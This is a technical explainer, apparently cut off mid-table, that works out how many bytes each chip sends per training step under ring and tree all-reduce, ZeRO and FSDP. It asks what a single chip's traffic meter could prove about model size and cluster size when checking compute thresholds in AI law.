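# What one chip's network traffic reveals about a training run: model size but not cluster size

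## Data-parallel training, all-reduce and byte counters

Developers train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. Here, a chip means any processor built for AI work, such as a GPU or TPU. The chips process different portions of the training text, and at every update of the model they add up their results over a network, an operation called all-reduce. With the usual algorithms, the number of bytes each chip sends depends closely on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips.

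This matters for AI governance because several laws attach duties to the total computation that goes into a model. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report that total, and researchers have proposed meters on the chips as a check. A meter that counts one chip's outgoing bytes would reveal a good deal about the model but very little about how many other chips were working on it.

### What happens in a training step

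A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words (in English, a token averages about three quarters of a word). During training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a text, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four phases. In the first, the forward pass, the model makes predictions from text. The second, the backward pass, computes the gradients, one number for each parameter that gives the change in the prediction error if that parameter moved a little. A chip's memory can rarely hold all the text for one round, so in the third phase the chip repeats both passes on several smaller portions and adds the gradients together. The fourth phase then updates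 all the parameters once, which completes a step. The text that goes into one step is the batch, and language-model runs typically use batches of 1 to 10 million tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the batch was about 3.2 million tokens.

The gradients from a training step form a list with one entry per parameter, however much text the step processes. Adding the lists from sixteen portions of the batch gives another list of the same length. This is why much of the arithmetic about network traffic doesn't depend on batch size.

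Training a frontier model on one chip would take too long. Avesani and colleagues measured about 105,000 tokens per second when training a model the size of GPT-2 on a single NVIDIA L40S. Assuming that speed is inversely proportional to model size, they estimated that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take more than three years. They call the estimate highly simplified, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor before anyone would train a frontier model on one chip.

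The simplest remedy is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips compute different gradients because their shares differ, and if each applied only its own, the copies would no longer match after the first step. The chips therefore add up their gradients and all apply the same sum. The error on a batch is the sum of the errors on its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if a single chip had computed the gradient from the whole batch.

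In the tutorial's worked example, eight chips train a 128-million-parameter model on batches of 524,288 tokens, so each chip handles 65,536 tokens per step. At 2 bytes per value, each chip contributes 256 MB of gradients to the all-reduce. With sixteen chips and the same batch, each chip would handle half as many tokens but still contribute 256 MB.

### All-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather

NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, part of the documentation for its communication library, defines three operations that recur below. For now, it is enough to know what each chip holds before and after each one. Suppose that chips A and B each hold a list of four gradients.

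| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | A: 1, 2, 3, 4. B: 10, 20, 30, 40 | A and B both: 11, 22, 33, 44 |
| Reduce-scatter | A: 1, 2, 3, 4. B: 10, 20, 30, 40 | A: 11, 22. B: 33, 44 |
| All-gather | A: 11, 22. B: 33, 44 | A and B both: 11, 22, 33, 44 |

After an all-reduce, every chip has the complete sum. After a reduce-scatter, each chip has the sum for only one piece of the list, which would be a hundredth of the list if there were a hundred chips. In an all-gather, each chip starts with one piece and ends with all of them, without any addition. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce, as the table shows and NVIDIA's documentation states.

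The definitions leave open how the data gets from chip to chip. That choice decides how many bytes each chip sends.

### Symbols, and one small run

In this example, a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 chips for 20,000 steps. The chips share each batch of a million tokens. Each gradient takes up 2 bytes, so a full set takes up 2 GB.

| Symbol | Meaning | In this run |
|---|---|---|
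| P | Parameters in the model | 1 billion |
| s | Bytes per gradient value | 2 |
| M | Gradient bytes, P × s | 2 GB |
| n | Cluster size: chips taking part in the run | 100 |
| r | Group size: chips in one all-reduce | 100 |
| b | Tokens per chip per step | 10,000 |
| K | Steps in the run | 20,000 |

Here r equals n because every chip handles the whole model, which is rarely possible with large models. A hundred billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 200 GB, and training usually needs several times the memory of the parameters alone. So developers also divide the model itself among chips, which is called model parallelism. Each chip then has gradients only for its own part and sums them only with the chips that hold the same part. If the developer in the example cut the model into four equal parts and kept all hundred chips, each all-reduce would involve 25 chips.

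### Where the 6 comes from

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that chips use for fractions. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Nearly all the work in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes two operations, because the chip multiplies it by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass takes twice as many. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, derives this for a single layer, with two operations per parameter to carry the error signal back to the layer's inputs and two more to find the parameters' gradients. The GPT-3 paper, *Language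 Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also arrives at 6 by counting one addition and one multiplication per active parameter, then multiplying by three to include the backward pass.

P in the formula counts only active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. In a dense model that means every parameter, but other designs send each token through only some of them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) justifies using the rule for its own experiments on the ground that its models are dense. It treats reinforcement learning separately because there the model also generates text, which takes a forward pass without a backward one. The rule also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the square of the text's length, so the estimate gets worse for very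 long inputs.

Tokens accumulate step by step, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), following Kaplan and colleagues (2020), writes the total as 6 × parameters × tokens per step × steps. If the batch size changes during a run, the calculation has to go one step at a time; *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) logs the tokens in each step and sums. For a run with constant batches, the tokens per step are n × b, so

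C ≈ 6 × P × n × b × K

The small run above comes to 6 × 10^9 × 100 × 10,000 × 20,000, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Compute is proportional to the cluster size n, just as it is to the number of parameters, so doubling n doubles the compute if each chip still handles 10,000 tokens per step for 20,000 steps.

### Why the total matters in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the version of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose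 AI Models* (2025), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

In December 2026, the only US thresholds in force are in California state law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or at release and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10^26 threshold, but their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

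Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies that hosted clusters above set thresholds for computing speed and network bandwidth. The federal government revoked the order in January 2025.

All these rules need a value for C, which the developer supplies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method of estimation and describe two common ones in the annex. A provider can work from the model's architecture, as in the formula above, or from its hardware, starting with the number of chips. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. That margin is wide near a threshold, since a provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be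 within it.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU's rules, the revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all lack an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure is accurate. California's approach gives public bodies a larger role on paper. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their risk practices while empowering government to verify their claims. Verifying a compute total would still require a source of information other than the company.

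### What a meter on a chip could count

The chip is an obvious place to measure traffic. Existing hardware already records much of the relevant data. NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, and for traffic over both NVLink, which joins chips directly, and PCIe, which joins a chip to the rest of its server. But engineers added these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the least secure against an owner who wants to cheat.

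In April 2026, Ansari rated metering that could withstand such an owner as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. One design would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Another would put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all the data going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

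A meter could count operations, bytes or time. Operations are the unit used in the laws, but a chip's count would not exactly match the legal total. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of their totals, but a counter on the chip would include it. The more serious problem, for anyone with access to a single chip, is that its counter records only that chip's share of the work.

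A count of bytes sent reveals neither the training text nor the model's parameters, so a company should find it easier to accept. Avesani and colleagues, drawing on earlier measurements, describe the traffic as predictable and repetitive, with short bursts of transfer between stretches of computation. A byte counter that also records times might therefore show individual training steps as well as the total.

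Covering every chip in a large cluster would be a big undertaking, and some proposals require less. In one that Ansari reviews, inspectors would examine logs from a sample of the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying which chips are connected as a separate task from verifying how much compute they used. Suppose an inspector has just one chip from a run, with a byte counter that nobody has tampered with. What can the inspector prove from the count about the model and about the run?

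## Why ring and tree all-reduce send about twice the gradient bytes

To estimate a model's size from a byte count, the inspector has to know how many bytes each chip sends in an all-reduce of M gradient bytes. That depends on the algorithm, which on NVIDIA chips usually comes from NCCL, the company's communication library. According to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), NCCL mainly uses two algorithms, in which the chips pass their data either around a ring or up and down a tree.

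### A ring of four chips

Suppose chips A, B, C and D form a ring, in which A sends only to B, B only to C, C only to D, and D only to A. The ring describes only which chip sends to which, and the cables can run through switches in many layouts. Each chip has a list of four gradients, and all four chips need the sum of the lists. A's numbers are in the units, B's in the tens, C's in the hundreds and D's in the thousands, so the digits of a partial sum show which chips have contributed to it. Bold type marks the number that each chip has just updated.

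| After round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| 1 | 1, 2, **3003**, 4 | 10, 20, 30, **44** | **110**, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, **2200**, 3000, 4000 |
| 2 | 1, **2202**, 3003, 4 | 10, 20, **3033**, 44 | 110, 200, 300, **444** | **1110**, 2200, 3000, 4000 |
| 3 | **1111**, 2202, 3003, 4 | 10, **2222**, 3033, 44 | 110, 200, **3333**, 444 | 1110, 2200, 3000, **4444** |
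| 4 | 1111, 2202, 3003, **4444** | **1111**, 2222, 3033, 44 | 110, **2222**, 3333, 444 | 1110, 2200, **3333**, 4444 |
| 5 | 1111, 2202, **3333**, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3033, **4444** | **1111**, 2222, 3333, 444 | 1110, **2222**, 3333, 4444 |
| 6 | 1111, **2222**, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, **3333**, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, **4444** | **1111**, 2222, 3333, 4444 |

Rounds 1 to 3 are a reduce-scatter. In round 1, A sends its fourth number to B, B its first to C, C its second to D, and D its third to A. Each chip adds the number it receives to its own number in the same position. In rounds 2 and 3, each chip sends the sum it just made to the next chip, which adds its own number in that position. After round 3, each chip has one finished number, the sum of all four chips' numbers in that position.

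Rounds 4 to 6 are an all-gather. Each chip sends its finished number to the next chip, which overwrites its own unfinished version. Each chip then forwards whatever it has just received until all four have the complete list.

Chip A sends six numbers. In the reduce-scatter it sends the fourth, third and second, but not the first, which it will finish itself. In the all-gather it sends the first, fourth and third, but not the second, which B has finished. So A sends nearly the whole list twice, once as partial sums and once as finished sums. Six numbers are one and a half times the length of the list, and B, C and D each send the same amount.

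The order of sending in this example comes from Patarasuk and Yuan (2009), in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*. They combined a ring reduce-scatter and a ring all-gather that other researchers had already developed, and showed that the combination sends as little data as possible. They also note that the chips add up different parts of the list in different orders, which can change the last digits because of rounding. In the table, for example, the first sum starts at B and ends at A, and the fourth starts at A and ends at D. All the chips still end up with identical lists, as data parallelism requires, because one chip finishes each sum and the others copy it.

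### The formula for any number of chips

In a real run each of the four positions would be a piece of the list, with millions of gradients in it. With r chips, each chip cuts its list into r pieces of M/r bytes and sends one piece per round. The reduce-scatter takes r − 1 rounds and the all-gather another r − 1, so

bytes sent per chip = 2 × (r − 1) × M/r = 2(r − 1)/r × M

and all r chips together send r times as much:

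total bytes sent = 2(r − 1) × M

Adding chips increases the number of rounds but shrinks the piece sent in each round, so the total each chip sends changes little. The last two columns below use the 2 GB of gradients from the small run in the previous section.

| Chips in the all-reduce (r) | Sent per chip | Per chip, M = 2 GB | All chips, M = 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0000 × M | 2.000 GB | 4 GB |
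| 8 | 1.7500 × M | 3.500 GB | 28 GB |
| 64 | 1.9688 × M | 3.938 GB | 252 GB |
| 1,024 | 1.9980 × M | 3.996 GB | 4,092 GB |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 × M | 4.000 GB | 65,532 GB |

Going from 64 chips to 16,384 multiplies total traffic by 260 but raises the byte count on any one chip by only 1.6 percent, because the added chips send nearly all the extra bytes. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the count on every chip. In the small run, each of the 100 chips sends 3.96 GB per step.

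The formula assumes that the list divides evenly into r pieces. If it doesn't, every piece has to be as large as the largest, and Patarasuk and Yuan warn that this can add a lot of traffic when the list is short and the number of chips is large. For gradients the effect is tiny. A billion values split among 16,384 chips is about 61,035.2 per piece, so rounding up to 61,036 adds about one part in 70,000.

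NCCL's own ring has the same count. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists what each chip does in every step of a ring all-reduce, based on the library's source code. There are 2r − 1 steps, and a chip sends a piece in each of them except the last, where it only receives, so it sends 2(r − 1) pieces in total. The factor 2(r − 1)/r also appears in the code of NVIDIA's speed test for the library. The test measures how fast an all-reduce gets through its data and multiplies that speed by the factor, so that engineers can compare the result with the speed of the hardware. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, calculates the factor as 2 × 7/8 for eight chips.

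### Why a cleverer algorithm cannot send much less

A developer can't do much to cut the traffic, or to hide the size of the model, by changing which chip sends what to which. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that any all-reduce among r chips sends at least 2(r − 1) × M bytes in total. The average chip therefore sends at least 2(r − 1)/r × M bytes, which is exactly what every chip in a ring sends.

The proof needs to cover only one position in the list, where each chip holds one number, because each position is summed separately. Each message then carries either one chip's number or the sum of several chips' numbers. The claim is that r chips need at least 2(r − 1) messages before all of them can compute the full sum.

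Two chips need two messages, because after a single message the sender still lacks the other chip's number. The rest of the proof shows that each additional chip adds at least two messages. In any scheme that works for r + 1 chips, some chip Z receives the last message. The other r chips get no data from that message, so they must already have everything they need, and a scheme for those r chips alone can use one fewer message.

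Now leave Z's number out of the sum and subtract it from every partial sum that contains it. The remaining messages give the other r chips the sum of their own r numbers. Z must have sent at least one of these messages, since otherwise its number could not have reached the others. If some message contained only Z's number, it is now empty, and the scheme can drop it too. Otherwise, let Y be the chip that received Z's first message, and let Y take over Z's part, receiving everything the others sent to Z and sending everything Z sent. The message from Z to Y would now go from Y to itself, so the scheme can drop it.

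Either way, this leaves a working scheme for r chips with at least two fewer messages. So if r chips need at least 2(r − 1) messages, r + 1 chips need at least 2r. By induction from two chips, the bound holds for every larger number of chips.

A simple scheme reaches the minimum by having every chip but one send its numbers to the remaining chip, which then returns the sum to each of the others. Each step takes r − 1 messages. But the remaining chip sends (r − 1) × M bytes, while the others send M each. The ring sends the same total but spreads it evenly across the chips, so it is much faster for long lists.

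The proof assumes that the chips don't compress the data, that the gradients are independent, so no chip can calculate one from another, and that messages contain only original numbers or sums of them. It also assumes that the chips do all the adding and sending themselves. If switches in the network add up the numbers, they take over part of the sending, and a chip's own counter can fall well below the bound. The bound is on the total the chips send, so it guarantees only that at least one chip sends the average amount or more, and a particular chip can send less. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (Träff, 2024) gives a version for individual chips, in which each chip must send 2(r − 1) pieces if they share the additions equally.

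Since it is a minimum, the bound is also no protection against padding. A chip can always send bytes that the sum doesn't need.

Many patterns besides the ring send the same number of bytes. Träff describes one in which the chips send several pieces at a time to partners farther away. With 22 chips, each chip sends 11 pieces to the chip 11 places along, then 5 pieces to the chip 6 places along, then 3, 1 and 1 to nearer ones. This reduce-scatter sends 21 pieces per chip in 5 rounds, while a ring takes 21 rounds to send the same number. Running the pattern backwards does the all-gather and sends another 21 pieces, so a counter that recorded only totals would show the same value for either method.

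Libraries can also arrange rings in two levels. NVIDIA's *Massively Scale Your Deep Learning Training with NCCL 2.4* describes a version in which the chips in each machine first do a reduce-scatter among themselves. The machines then run all-reduces on the resulting pieces, and the chips in each machine finish with an all-gather. For 128 machines with 8 chips each, a chip sends 1.75 × M inside its machine and about 0.25 × M to other machines. The total is 1.998 × M, the same as for a single ring of 1,024 chips. Only about an eighth of that leaves the machine, so a meter on the outside links alone would measure far less traffic.

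### What each chip sends in a tree

A ring of 16,384 chips needs 32,766 rounds for each all-reduce, and every round adds a small delay. A tree needs far fewer steps in sequence. In a binary tree, one chip is the root, and each chip has at most two others below it, called its children. A chip without children is a leaf. The leaves send their lists to their parents. Each parent adds its own list to those it receives and sends the sum up the tree, until the root has the total. The root then sends the total to its children, which pass it down until it reaches the leaves.

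| Position in the tree | Sent upwards | Sent downwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | M | nothing | M |
| Inner chip with two children | M | 2M | 3M |
| Root with two children | nothing | 2M | 2M |

In a tree of seven chips, the four leaves send 4M bytes in total, the two inner chips send 6M and the root sends 2M. The sum is 12M, or 2(7 − 1) × M, the same as for a ring of seven. The tree and ring totals match for any number of chips r, because every chip in the tree except the root has one link to its parent, and each of those r − 1 links carries M bytes up and M bytes down.

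The total is as low as it can be, but an inner chip sends three times as much as a leaf. An inspector with one counter who didn't know where its chip sat in the tree couldn't tell a model with 1 billion parameters from one with 3 billion. Developers also have reason to dislike this arrangement, because the other chips have to wait for the inner chips, which have the most to send. Träff notes that such trees lose bandwidth in proportion to the number of children per chip.

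The remedy is to use two trees at once. At least half the chips in a binary tree are leaves, so it is possible to build a second tree in which the leaves of the first become inner chips and the inner chips become leaves. Each tree then handles half of the list. A chip that is a leaf in one tree and an inner chip in the other sends

M/2 + 3M/2 = 2M

Peter Sanders, Jochen Speck and Jesper Larsson Träff published this double binary tree in 2009, and NVIDIA added it to version 2.4 of NCCL. In NVIDIA's layout, each of the two roots has only one child. A root therefore sends M/2 down its own tree and M/2 up the other tree, where it is a leaf, for a total of M. All the other chips send 2M. With 1,024 chips, 1,022 send 2M and two send M, so the total is 2,046M, which again matches the formula. If the number of chips is odd, one of them can be a leaf in both trees, and it also sends only M.

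Apart from these exceptions, a chip in a double tree sends 2M whether the tree has ten chips or ten thousand. In a ring, the multiple of M rises slowly with r.

### A measurement on eight chips

These calculations treat each chip as a separate point in the tree, but 4 or 8 chips often share a machine. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL's tree branches only between machines. Inside a machine, NCCL links the chips in a chain. The first chip sends its list to the second, which adds its own and sends the sum to the third, and so on to the far end. The result then travels back along the chain. A chip in the middle sends M in each direction, and a chip at either end sends only M in total.

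In *SNOOPIE*, Issa, Sasongko and colleagues (2024) observed this on a machine with eight NVIDIA A100s. Their tool, Snoopie, adds code to a program to record every access to another chip's memory. They ran NVIDIA's all-reduce test once with each algorithm. With the tree, the traffic formed a chain in which the two chips at the ends handled less data than the six between them, as the design predicts, whereas with the ring, traffic was almost equal on all eight. They also saw a balanced chain when they used data parallelism to train CosmoFlow, a model that estimates properties of the universe from the distribution of matter.

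A chain of eight chips and a ring of eight also send the same total, 14M. In the chain, six chips send 2M each and two send M each, while in the ring every chip sends 1.75M. Snoopie made programs run between 2 and 96 times slower, so it is suitable for debugging but not for monitoring a long training run. However, it recorded transfers between real chips, not the output of a model.

When an all-reduce spans several machines, the chip that connects its machine to the others sends more data. If one chip handled all of an eight-chip machine's outside traffic in both trees, it would send 3M, with 2M going to other machines and M along the chain. The next six chips would send 2M each and the last would send M, so the average would be 2M, but individual counters would differ by up to a factor of three. The spread is probably smaller in practice, because NCCL divides each all-reduce among parallel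 channels, which can leave the machine through different network cards. An inspector who could read all the counters in one machine wouldn't need to know how the traffic was split among its chips, since the average stays close to 2M.

### Direct exchange, which would reveal the number of chips

A more obvious way to do an all-reduce would be for every chip to send its whole list to every other chip and then add up all the lists itself. Each chip would send (r − 1) × M bytes, or 198 GB per step in the small run, with 100 chips and 2 GB of gradients. An inspector who knew M from another source could divide 198 by 2 and add one to get the number of chips.

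*Trivance* (Jürß, Addanki and Schmid, 2026) compares all-reduce methods by steps and by bytes, and lists sending whole lists among the approaches that minimize delay. Recursive doubling is between direct exchange and the ring. Each chip swaps its complete running sum with a partner one place away, then two places away, then four, and so on. With 1,024 chips, every chip has the total after ten rounds and has sent its full list ten times.

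| Method | Sent per chip | r = 8 | r = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2(r − 1)/r × M | 1.75M | 2.00M |
| Double binary tree, most chips | 2M | 2M | 2M |
| Recursive doubling with whole lists | log₂(r) × M | 3M | 10M |
| Direct exchange of whole lists | (r − 1) × M | 7M | 1,023M |

Large runs avoid direct exchange because it would take too long. The network links in the supercomputer that Hu and colleagues used for their tests carry 25 GB per second in each direction. At that speed, direct exchange would take 7.9 seconds to send 198 GB, while a ring would take 0.16 seconds to send 3.96 GB. Over the 20,000 steps of the small run, direct exchange would take 44 hours and a ring 53 minutes. With 16,384 chips, direct exchange would take 22 minutes per step.

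Having every chip send its full list to every other chip would also waste arithmetic. With 100 chips, each would add full lists 99 times, whereas in a ring each adds pieces a hundredth as long 99 times. Hu and colleagues explain that NCCL's basic operations work best when a chip exchanges data with one partner, or up to three in some trees, and less well when all the chips send to one another.

Exchanging data with many partners doesn't by itself increase the amount a chip sends. Träff mentions a method for fully connected networks in which each chip sends every other chip only the piece that the recipient is responsible for adding up, then sends its own finished piece back to all the others. Each chip sends 2(r − 1)/r × M in total, the same as in a ring. The total keeps growing with r only when chips send their whole lists repeatedly.

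Methods that send more bytes make sense when the lists are very short. Singhania and colleagues built an all-reduce for inference that uses recursive doubling between machines. For messages between 128 KB and 2 MB, it was up to 1.9 times faster than NCCL on one type of network and up to 3.6 times on another. The gradients of a billion-parameter model are at least a thousand times larger than the largest of these messages.

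### When libraries choose a ring or a tree

NCCL picks an algorithm for each operation by estimating how long the alternatives would take. NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU to GPU Communication* lists message size, the number of chips and network layout among the inputs. Cluster operators can override the choice with a plug-in.

The choice between a ring and a tree is a trade-off between bandwidth and delay. *Summit NCCL* (2019), a set of slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory about one of its supercomputers, reports that rings use 100 percent of the available bandwidth and trees 95 percent. But the delay in a ring grows in proportion to the number of chips, while in a tree it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Rings are therefore better for long lists, and trees for short lists or very large groups.

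In NVIDIA's worked example, with 32 chips in four machines, trees were the better choice for messages up to 12.6 MB, and rings were better from there up to about 4.3 GB, the largest size in the range. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on 16 machines. In 2009, on a cluster with 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan's ring outperformed the most widely used alternative for messages longer than 256 KB. They expected the crossover to occur at a much larger message size with more processors, because a ring would then need more rounds.

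Singhania and colleagues give formulas that allow a rough comparison of the two algorithms. A ring takes 2(r − 1) delays plus the time to send 2(r − 1)/r × M bytes. A tree takes nearly the same time to send the data, but its number of delays is about twice the number of links in the chain inside a machine, plus twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines. Hu and colleagues put the delay at about 6 microseconds per hop for the protocol NCCL uses for large messages.

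With 100 chips and 2 GB of gradients, the delays in a ring total about 1 millisecond, while sending the data takes 158 milliseconds, so a tree would save almost nothing. With 16,384 chips in machines of eight, the delays in a ring total 197 milliseconds, more than the 160 milliseconds for sending the data. In a tree they total about 0.2 milliseconds. So a very large group might well use a tree even for 2 GB of gradients. In NVIDIA's own tests on 24,576 chips, trees likewise cut the delay by a factor of up to 180.

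The byte count is about the same whether the library chooses ring or tree. A training run could use both, if its software split the gradients into several all-reduces of different sizes, and most chips would still send about 2M per step.

The choice between ring and tree exists only for a complete all-reduce. In NCCL 2.19, the version Hu and colleagues analysed, a reduce-scatter or an all-gather on its own uses a ring unless the cluster has special switching hardware. With a ring, each chip sends (r − 1)/r × M bytes in either operation, half of what it sends in a complete all-reduce.

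## ZeRO and FSDP: two to three times the model's bytes per step

In plain data parallelism, every chip keeps a complete copy of the model and of all the data needed to update it. Large models take up more memory than a chip has, so developers divide this data among the chips, which fetch the missing parts from one another as needed. The fetching can add to the traffic, but each chip's traffic is still a small multiple of the model's size and hardly depends on the number of chips.

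### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, but training it takes at least 24 GB of memory, as Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ZeRO*. They assumed mixed-precision training, in which chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers for speed but also keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. They also assumed that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter.

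| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three items are the optimizer data, which makes up three quarters of the total. In the small run from the first section, with 1 billion parameters and 100 chips, each chip would store 16 GB. The cluster would store 1.6 TB in total, all but 16 GB of it duplicates. The count excludes activations, the intermediate results that a chip saves in the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

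### The three stages of ZeRO

ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) is a Microsoft method that removes the duplicates in three stages, each dividing up more of the data than the one before.

Stage 1 divides the optimizer data. With 100 chips, each chip updates one hundredth of the parameters and keeps optimizer data only for those. It needs the summed gradients for that hundredth alone, and a reduce-scatter delivers exactly that. After the update, an all-gather gives every chip the complete set of new parameters. Stage 1 in effect moves the update in between the two halves of an all-reduce. The second half now carries parameters instead of gradients, but the list is just as long. (A less careful version could run a complete all-reduce and then gather the parameters as well, which would send 3M instead of 2M.)

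Stage 2 divides the gradients too. Whenever the backward pass finishes the gradients for part of the model, the chips run a reduce-scatter on them. Each chip keeps its share of the sums and deletes the rest. The operations and the number of bytes are the same as in stage 1.

In stage 3 the chips also divide the parameters, so none of them holds the complete model. They all-gather each part of the model just before the forward pass reaches it and delete it right afterwards. They gather the parameters again for the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. They no longer need an all-gather after the update, because the next forward pass gathers the new parameters.

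Plain data parallelism and ZeRO stages 1 and 2 use the equivalent of two ring operations per step, and stage 3 uses three. Each operation moves (r − 1)/r × M bytes per chip. The memory figures below are from Rajbhandari and colleagues' example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips.

| Method | Each chip keeps in full | Memory per chip | Operations in a step | Sent per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
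| Plain data parallelism | Everything | 120 GB | All-reduce | 2(r − 1)/r × M |
| Stage 1 | Parameters, gradients | 31.4 GB | Reduce-scatter, all-gather | 2(r − 1)/r × M |
| Stage 2 | Parameters | 16.6 GB | Reduce-scatter, all-gather | 2(r − 1)/r × M |
| Stage 3 | Nothing | 1.9 GB | Two all-gathers, reduce-scatter | 3(r − 1)/r × M |

Stages 1 and 2 therefore save a lot of memory without extra traffic. But the savings are limited because every chip still holds all the parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that, even with 1,024 chips, a model with a trillion parameters would need 2,013 GB per chip in stage 2, compared with 15.6 GB in stage 3. For the largest models, a developer has to use stage 3 or split the computation itself among chips.

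Memory and traffic respond very differently to extra chips. In the small run, with M = 2 GB, stage 3 would give these values:

| Chips (r) | Stored per chip | Sent per chip per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 GB | 5.25 GB |
| 64 | 250 MB | 5.91 GB |
| 1,024 | 15.6 MB | 5.99 GB |
| 16,384 | 1.0 MB | 6.00 GB |

Going from 64 chips to 16,384 cuts the memory per chip by a factor of 256 but barely changes the traffic per chip. Each chip has to fetch the part of the model it doesn't store, and with 64 chips that is already nearly the whole model.

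### FSDP

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models, has its own version of stage 3 called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Sharding means dividing stored data among chips. The developer groups the model's layers into units, and the chips gather and delete one unit at a time (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023, *PyTorch FSDP*). A chip therefore needs room for its own share of the model plus the largest complete unit. PyTorch's documentation recommends one unit per transformer block, the group of layers that a language model repeats many times. A model with 80 blocks would then run about 160 all-gathers and 80 reduce-scatters per step, which add up to the same 3M as three large operations.

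The multiple is slightly below 3 in practice. The backward pass starts where the forward pass ended, so FSDP keeps the outermost unit in memory instead of deleting it and immediately gathering it again. In the documentation's example, this unit holds the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. If these tables made up 4 percent of the parameters, the multiple would be 2.96.

### When a step has several micro-batches

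When a chip's share of the batch doesn't fit in memory, the chip processes it in smaller portions called micro-batches. In plain data parallelism, micro-batches don't affect the traffic, because the chips can run a single all-reduce after the last one.

Under full sharding it can affect the traffic a great deal. The chips delete the parameters after using them, so they have to gather them again for each micro-batch, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*. For the gradients, FSDP offers a choice. The chips can run a reduce-scatter after every micro-batch, or they can each store a full set of unsummed gradients and run one reduce-scatter at the end. With k micro-batches, the second option takes 2k all-gathers and one reduce-scatter:

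bytes sent per chip = (2k + 1) × (r − 1)/r × M

If the chips run a reduce-scatter after every micro-batch, the multiple is 3k instead of 2k + 1. Stage 2 also sends more data if the chips don't store full gradients between micro-batches, because it then needs k reduce-scatters and one all-gather. The table leaves out the factor (r − 1)/r, which is close to 1 in large groups.

| Method | 1 micro-batch | 4 micro-batches | 8 micro-batches |
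|---|---|---|---|
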